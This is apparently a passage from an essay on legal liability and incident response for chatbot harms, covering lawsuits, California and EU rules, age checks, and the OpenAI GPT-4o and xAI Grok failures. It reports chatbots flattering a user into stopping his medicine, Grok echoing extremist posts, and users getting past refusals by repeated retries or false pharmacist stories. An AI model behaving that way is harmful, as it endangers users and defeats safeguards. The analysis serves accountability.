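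OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law generally imposes no duty to control what other people do, and the main exceptions depend on a special relationship. In 1976, for example, the California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot company can have the same kind of information about a user, although it is not a therapist.

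Cases differ greatly in how much the company knew. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 have filed seven suits against OpenAI. They allege that it failed to report the attacker to the authorities even though her account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). In a suit described by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a woman says she told OpenAI the name of a user who was generating false clinical reports about her and sending them to her family and colleagues. She alleges that the company "chose not to intervene". If these accounts are true, OpenAI can hardly claim that it had no reason to look in either case, even if it can make that claim about Florida State.

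The gunman's guilt would not necessarily reduce what OpenAI owes, even in a state with proportional liability. In 1997 the Florida Supreme Court heard the case of a man shot in a shop's car park, and refused to let the negligent defendants shift part of the fault to the attacker. It reasoned that security is meant to stop such attacks, so a business that neglected it should not pay less because one occurred. Florida has since changed this rule for owners and managers of property. If courts still apply the older reasoning to a chatbot's safeguards, a company that carelessly failed to guard against violent users could not reduce its share because those users were violent. That fits the moral view that a malicious user can be fully to blame without reducing the company's blame.

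Joshi also has to overcome the free-speech argument. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has told the court OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

### Section 230

American websites have long relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that prevents courts from treating them as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user libels someone on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network. Joshi argues in advance in the complaint that Section 230 does not protect OpenAI.

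The statute treats anyone who helped to create or develop a piece of information, even in part, as one of its providers. A chatbot writes new sentences, so the company behind it cannot easily say that they came entirely from someone else. The defence would be strongest where the chatbot only repeated a user's words, as Tay did when users told it to "repeat after me". It would be weak for the medicine schedule, because the model wrote the schedule, even though the man supplied a false story.

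User steering matters less under Section 230 than companies might hope. Even if a user shaped a reply over hundreds of messages, the reply isn't purely the user's information if the model also developed the content. This is close to Neff and Nagy's idea that what a chatbot does depends on both the user and the technology.

Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by attacking a product's design. According to Law360's *Mealey's Cyber Tech & E-Commerce* (2026), the highest court in Massachusetts held in April 2026 that the law did not block the state's claims that Instagram's features addict young people, because the alleged harm came from the design, not from users' posts. That case concerned social media, but the reasoning is close to Judge Conway's in *Garcia*.

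### Suits by state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had already done so in June, so courts in nine states are considering similar claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, while knowing of dangers that it did too little to reduce. Their evidence includes the company's age ratings for its app and its unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research. The states also object to the collection of children's data, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

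State consumer-protection cases largely don't depend on who steered the conversation, because under most of these laws an attorney general can act against a misleading claim without proving that it caused a particular injury. If OpenAI told parents that a safeguard worked while knowing that it often failed, a teenager's skill at getting round it would be no defence. That skill might help the state's case, since several of the complaints cite how easy some of the safeguards are to evade.

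The suits can also impose forward-looking responsibility, because a court can order a company to change its behaviour. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had additional safety measures in place (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). That is a very broad remedy for misleading advertising, and it would also affect people who use the models safely. Penalties paid to a state also do not necessarily compensate anyone who was hurt.

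### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the medicine case, neither D nor P could therefore escape liability by saying that the model produced the praise on its own. A user sued by a stranger over a chatbot's output could not use that defense either.

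Defendants can still contest liability under AB 316 by disputing causation, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm or presenting evidence of other people's fault. D could still blame P, and both could still blame the man. The statute rules out the model as a culprit, as Keshet would, but it leaves part of Matthias's argument intact. The maker of his learning lift could no longer say that the lift decided for itself, but it could say that no careful maker would have predicted the decision. Judges will have to stop companies from presenting the barred defence as an argument about foreseeability.

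The statute also lets jurors shift the machine's share of the blame to the user or the victim, as Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors often did. It has no rule assigning that share to the company.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a similar view of AI systems in August 2026. It ruled that under the federal law against hacking, a person, not the AI agent, "accesses" a computer, according to Techdirt's *Negligence* (2026). The article adds that the hard part is working out which person.

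### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles several questions that American courts are still deciding. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, which removes most of the dispute over whether a chatbot is one. Liability is strict and covers harms including death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. Distress that falls short of medically recognised damage is not covered, which could exclude some people whose photographs a stranger has sexualised.

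A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and the preamble extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, including the foreseeable behaviour of children. They must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A company that retains control of its software through updates cannot avoid liability merely because a defect appeared later. Voinea and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot company has more responsibility than a novelist because it can change its product after release.

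Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause harm, the company's liability to the victim stays the same, though it may be able to recover money from the third party under national law. If the injured person was at fault, a court may reduce or remove the company's liability. So a malicious user's steering of the chatbot would not reduce what a company owed a stranger, but the man's lie about being a pharmacist could reduce what D and P owed him. The directive leaves the size of the reduction to national courts.

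If D's model was a defective component of P's app, the man could claim the full amount due to him from either company. Neither could exclude this liability in its terms of service. The rule gives each company a reason to check on the other, as Floridi hoped his own rule would.

The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Once an injured person has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Disclosure would help the man find out what D had tested, though he would still need some evidence that the praise affected what he did.

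In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper's health column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours rather than minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the paper it was printed on. The revised directive still excludes information as such, including the content of e-books. D and P could argue that the medicine schedule, like the horseradish column, is information. The man would answer that nobody at either company wrote the schedule, and that software is itself defective if it generates a dangerous schedule for anybody who claims to be a pharmacist.

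## Duties in design and after an incident

A lawsuit begins after someone has been hurt and may take years. A chatbot company has to decide much earlier which safeguards to build. After an incident, it has to act within hours or days, long before anyone has settled who was to blame. It can have these forward-looking duties even if it has done nothing wrong.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, turns some of these duties into rules for companion chatbots. It applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to people in the state, which includes the platform but not a developer that only rents out its model. A chatbot counts if it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so a general-purpose chatbot may be covered even if most people use it for homework. New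 York had passed a similar law earlier in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

Several of SB 243's duties apply only to users the platform knows are minors, which rewards a company for not finding out. A second law, SB 1119, closes this loophole. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it is called "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The main differences, based on the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), are:

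| | SB 243 | SB 1119 (mostly from July 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Extra duties for users the platform knows are minors | Platform must determine users' ages or give everyone the children's protections |
| Crisis | Procedure to prevent suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services, for all users | For a child in imminent danger, also an alert to a linked parent or a direct route to a helpline |
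| Breaks | Reminder to known minors at least every three hours | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits |
| Memory | No rule | Off by default, with an exception for some users of 16 and 17 |
| Persona | No rule, apart from sexual content for known minors | Reasonable measures against claims to have feelings, romance and excessive flattery |
| Lawsuits | Injured people can claim their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | Injured children can claim actual damages; prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per child |

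In an emergency, the text Lecher reports on lets a company choose between alerting a linked parent and helping the child reach a helpline. This is weaker than the duty Lecher describes, which is to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. One reason to allow the choice is that some children are in danger from a parent.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors. California laws normally take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion. The replacement rules don't start until 1 July 2027, so California might not require any break reminders in the first half of that year.

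Neither law would have done much to protect the man who said he was a pharmacist. He was an adult, and stopping a medicine might not trigger a procedure designed for suicide and self-harm. If he had been 17, SB 1119's rule on excessive flattery could have covered the three weeks of praise, and its rule against trying to treat a child's health could have covered the schedule.

### Age checks and parental controls

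The platform can check ages when people sign up. Phone makers and app stores can help by telling a chatbot app a user's age bracket, and SB 1119 relies partly on them to do so. That could spare people from showing identity documents to every app they try.

Character.AI took the strictest approach to minors. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November, as Fortune (2025) reported. Until then it limited those users' chats to two hours a day, and later to less. It also introduced a new system for estimating users' ages and said teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters.

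OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT, but in a more restricted form. Its parental controls, launched in September 2025, let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set quiet hours and switch off memory. The parent can also receive an alert if OpenAI's reviewers see signs of acute distress. Parents can't use these controls if they don't know that their child uses ChatGPT. SB 1119 addresses this by making the strict settings the default and letting only a linked parent relax them.

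In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which accounts belong to people under 18, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) describes adults mistakenly placed in the teenage version, who may have to give an outside firm an official ID or a selfie video to get out. Age restrictions also hurt some teenagers. Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, mentions the anguish of some heavy users who lost their chats.

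There is little evidence on whether Character.AI's ban made teenagers safer or sent them to less careful apps. When the company announced it, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the age checks would work. But an imperfect check is better than a rule that nobody enforces. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) points out that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity all forbid children under 13. It adds that online services often can identify the children who use them but claim they can't and do nothing.

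### Crisis messages

Developers can train a model to respond well to someone in danger, and platforms can run separate software that interrupts the conversation. Interruptions can upset the people they are meant to help. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 long-term users of companion chatbots in November 2025. One said that ChatGPT's tone changed abruptly after a message about feelings, with a blue badge under the reply, and that "it feels like a punishment." Another had set off a filter by discussing female sexual health. Someone who feels punished for being open may be less open next time, which would make the next crisis harder to detect.

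A crisis message can also appear without helping anyone. By OpenAI's count, Adam Raine received more than 100 referrals to help. From July 2027, SB 243 will require platforms to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number could rise because more users are in danger, because the software has become oversensitive, or because one person has seen the same message a hundred times. It would be more useful to know what the chatbot did after each referral, especially whether it returned to the dangerous subject as soon as the user did. Platforms could measure this from their logs without tracking anyone outside the app.

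### Memory, persona and long sessions

The platform controls the chatbot's memory and usually its persona. OpenAI has said that memory sometimes made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence that this happened generally. Memory can also make a chatbot safer. If the chatbot in the medicine case had remembered that the man first asked about his own medicine, it would have had reason to doubt the leaflet. SB 1119 lets platforms keep information they need for a child's safety even when memory is off.

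The evidence that a persona matters is stronger, because a company can change one line of the hidden instructions and see how the replies change. xAI did this after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, as described below. But changing a persona can upset people who have become attached to it. One of the interviewed users accepted intervention in cases of suicide but objected to safeguards that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". Another said that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, it was as if the companion was "being ripped out of my arms". A company that has to change a persona for safety should tell users what is changing and why, but it shouldn't delay an urgent fix to do so.

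Break reminders barely inconvenience users, but there is little reason to expect them to help much. Many of the interviewed users understood the risk of dependence and kept using the product. Eom and colleagues conclude that warnings and better information alone are not enough when a product's value depends on emotional attachment. However, the sample did not include people who had quit, some of whom may well have heeded a warning.

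A break rests the user, but the model still reads the same earlier messages when the conversation resumes. Some models' safeguards weaken in long conversations, so a platform could start a new conversation after a break, or have a second copy of the model that took no part in the conversation review it. Hard time limits do more than reminders, but they can cut someone off in the middle of a crisis, and a teenager could use up SB 1119's daily limit on homework.

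### Resistance to false stories

Neither California law expressly requires a chatbot to be sceptical of what users tell it, although SB 1119 requires platforms to assess and reduce foreseeable risks to children. The developer can do the most about false claims, by training the model to detect when a user who has been refused then makes a claim that would justify the request. The platform can limit what the chatbot will do for all users, which is easier in a companion app than in a general-purpose chatbot.

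Users can get past some safeguards without a clever lie. One interviewed user described pressing the "retry" button after a refusal until the chatbot complied, on about the fifth attempt, and said it resisted less and less after that. The user found it hard to believe that the developers didn't know. A platform could disable the button after a refusal, or keep the refusal in the text that the model reads. Either change would inconvenience people whom the chatbot had refused by mistake, but they could still explain themselves in a new message.

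Tests with scripted users show that some models are much less credulous than others, so improvement is possible. A chatbot can also avoid having to detect every lie by giving an answer that is reasonably safe whether or not the user's story is true. For example, if a user claims to be a pharmacist writing a leaflet, the chatbot can give general information about the risks of stopping a medicine suddenly, but no day-by-day schedule. A real pharmacist could use that information and would hardly miss the schedule.

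### The first days after an incident

Suppose a hospital doctor writes to P about the man who stopped his medicine. P's first duty is to stop the harm, because other users may be getting the same praise. While it investigates, P can take the character offline or remove the instruction to be encouraging.

OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how a developer can respond after an incident. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

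X responded very differently when people used Grok to undress strangers in images. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X's safety team made no official response for nearly a week, then blamed users and threatened to suspend them, without announcing any fix to Grok. Suspending users one at a time does little while everyone else still has the same tool. X later limited the image function to paying users, which the deepfake expert Henry Ajder called "a blunt instrument" in Fortune (2026).

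Before P repairs anything, it should save the evidence, including the man's conversation, the character's instructions, any stored notes about him, and any warnings the software raised. P should also ask D to keep the exact version of the model, since D may soon replace it. Without all of these, nobody could replay the conversation to find out where the praise came from. Regulators sometimes have to insist on this step, as the European Commission did in January 2026 when it ordered X to preserve all internal documents and data about Grok.

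SB 1119 will require platforms to keep some children's conversations for at least three years, including after a death or serious self-harm that the platform knows is connected with the chatbot. The requirement doesn't cover the model version or the hidden instructions. Long storage also puts privacy at risk, because these conversations are some of the most private things people write. P should keep only what the investigation needs and let very few people read it.

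### Complaints that companies turned away

The people affected need help before the investigation is finished. A person at P should tell the man that the chatbot's advice was unsafe and that he should talk to a doctor before changing his medicine again. P should also look for other users who received similar praise. To do either, P must take a complaint seriously even if the person who made it may have contributed to the problem.

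A few of the users Eom and colleagues interviewed had the opposite experience. One user's Nomi.AI companion developed an unwanted sexual fetish, and the user tried for two or three weeks to stop it before deleting the companion. This user said that when people raised such problems in the app's forums, the lead developer told them they must have said something to cause it. The user also said that the company deleted negative posts and blocked people who asked questions in good faith. A second user received a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested that the user had probably tried to get round the safeguards. A third had filed a disability-rights complaint against OpenAI and had heard nothing after more than a month.

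These accounts are one-sided, and the researchers chose not to check them. All 20 users came from Reddit groups for people with AI companions, so the study can't show how often companies treat complaints this way. People who had bad experiences may also have more to say.

Still, the developer's reported reply could be true, since a user's stray remark can influence what a chatbot writes much later. But the user is being asked to prove that no such remark exists, when the platform has the logs and can look for it. If a company thinks a user steered the chatbot, it should find the message and show it to them. Even then, a chatbot that turns one ambiguous remark into weeks of unwanted sexual talk has a fault that the company should fix.

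### How OpenAI and xAI explained what went wrong

Once the immediate danger has passed, the company has to find out what contributed to it. Two accounts from 2025 show how differently companies can do this.

OpenAI mostly blamed its own decisions. It believed that the new training reward based on users' ratings, together with its other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI had therefore relied too much on users' approval both in training and in deciding to release the model. It did not blame users for this, and wrote that interpreting their feedback was "ultimately our responsibility".

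On 8 July 2025 Grok posted praise for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk first explained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager "to please and be manipulated", according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). He admitted a weakness in Grok but presented users as the instigators, much as Microsoft did when it described an attack on Tay. His explanation was also incomplete, because Grok made some of the posts without any such prompting, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes.

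xAI's later statement was better. It apologised and explained that an update had accidentally restored old instructions, which were active for 16 hours. The team had experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Together they made Grok go along with extremist posts in the same thread instead of refusing. On this account, users supplied the hatred, and xAI's instructions made Grok join in.

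| | OpenAI on GPT-4o | xAI on Grok |
|---|---|---|
| What users contributed | Ratings that favoured agreeable replies | Extremist posts that Grok imitated |
| What the company's design contributed | Training rewards and missing tests | An update that restored three harmful instructions |
| Human decision explained | Releasing the update despite testers' doubts | None |

xAI was more precise about which part of the system had failed. Investigators in the medicine case would want experiments like xAI's. But the statement presents the failure as a technical accident. Somebody at xAI had once written those instructions, and the statement does not explain who approved them or why testing had missed their return. OpenAI was less certain about the technical cause but explained the decision that let the problem through, which matters more for blame. Both accounts came from the companies themselves,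 and outsiders could check little of either.

### Notifying, correcting and publishing

P should tell D what happened, because other platforms that rent the same model may have the same problem. It should also inform users who received similar advice and any regulator the law requires it to notify. One question in the Florida State University lawsuit is whether a company must also warn people about a dangerous user. SB 1119 will require platforms to give outsiders a way to report risks to children, and the state's attorney general must set up a public complaints system by January 2028.

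A company can check a correction by running the harmful conversation again. xAI deleted the old instructions and replayed the posts that had prompted Grok's harmful replies. OpenAI promised to test future updates for sycophancy and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when other measurements look good. But returning to an earlier version doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so his parents' complaint concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o.

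Publishing the findings lets other companies avoid the same mistake. The programmer Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first statement about the update as "relatively thin", but he welcomed the second and compared it to a good report on a system failure. xAI said it would publish Grok's new instructions, which would let outsiders look for similar lines. SB 1119 is less helpful because the public will see only high-level summaries of the safety audits it requires. It also exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from those audits until 2032, which probably includes the makers of many companion apps.

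### Reviews that avoid blame

OpenAI's account names no employee. Many software companies write such "blameless" reports after a failure, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. Aviation works on a similar principle. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety problems to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise them for accidental violations that they report promptly.

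xAI did the opposite in February 2025, after Grok had briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, publicly blamed an unnamed employee who had changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone, Fortune (2025) reported. It would have been more useful to explain why one employee could do that without approval. An engineer who saw a colleague treated this way might think twice before reporting a mistake. Less than five months later, unwanted instructions reached Grok again.

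But a bereaved family is unlikely to accept that a process failed and nobody has to answer for it. A report without names can also protect the wrong people, since it doesn't separate a manager who overruled a warning from a tester who missed one. The public often can't tell whom to ask, either. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) found that none of the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek named the staff, managers or directors accountable for responsible AI.

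American air-crash investigations offer a partial solution. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its view of what caused a crash. The law bars people from using the Board's accident report in a lawsuit for damages, but lets them use the investigators' factual findings. After a death linked to a chatbot, the family and the court could get the logs, instructions, test results and dates of any warnings, while what employees say about their own mistakes in a safety interview stays protected. The protection should not cover anyone who knowingly ignored a danger or destroyed evidence. The company could also publicly name a senior executive to answer to the family for the company as a whole.

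The comparison has a serious weakness because the Board is independent, while a chatbot company investigates itself. A company could label every embarrassing document a safety interview and decide which mistakes were honest. Families also need to prove what employees knew, and those employees may be the only people who can tell them. Protected interviews are therefore easier to justify when an outside body runs the inquiry. SB 1119's auditors will be independent, but they will check a company's general compliance, not investigate a particular death.

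### What each theory would tell P to do

Suppose P's review finds that its software flagged the man's conversation in the second week, and that a moderator with thousands of flags to clear closed this one after a few seconds. The review would proceed differently depending on which of the theories discussed earlier it followed.

An investigator who followed actor-network theory would ask what made the flag so easy to close. The answer might include the length of the queue, the wording of the alert, a target for cases per hour, and the false story about a leaflet. This investigator would want to study the system before P changed it, and would probably save more evidence than anyone else. The investigation might lead to a redesigned queue, but it would not settle whether P should discipline the moderator or the manager who set the target.

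Someone persuaded by the responsibility-gap argument would begin with what each person knew and could have done. P would have to find out when each warning was given and who read it. If the manager had known for months that nobody could clear the queue properly, the manager would be to blame and there would be no gap. If nobody had known or could reasonably have known, P should say so openly and not blame the moderator to satisfy the public. P would still owe the man an explanation, on Kiener's view, and it should make someone clearly responsible for the queue from then on. This approach is risky because P is paying for the review and would be pleased to hear that nobody was at fault.

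Under Floridi's method, P and D would start correcting the outcome at once, without waiting to learn who was careless. If they weighted responsibility by how easily each could act, P would change the character's instructions that day, and D would begin the slower work of retraining the model. They would then check whether sick users still received praise for stopping treatment and, if so, try again. Because this review could succeed without anyone asking what the manager knew, it would do little to comfort the man.

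The theories also differ on when P could end the investigation. The first investigator would finish when the network explained how the chatbot came to praise him, and the second when it was clear who had known about the danger. Under Floridi's method, P could stop when the same messages no longer produced the praise.
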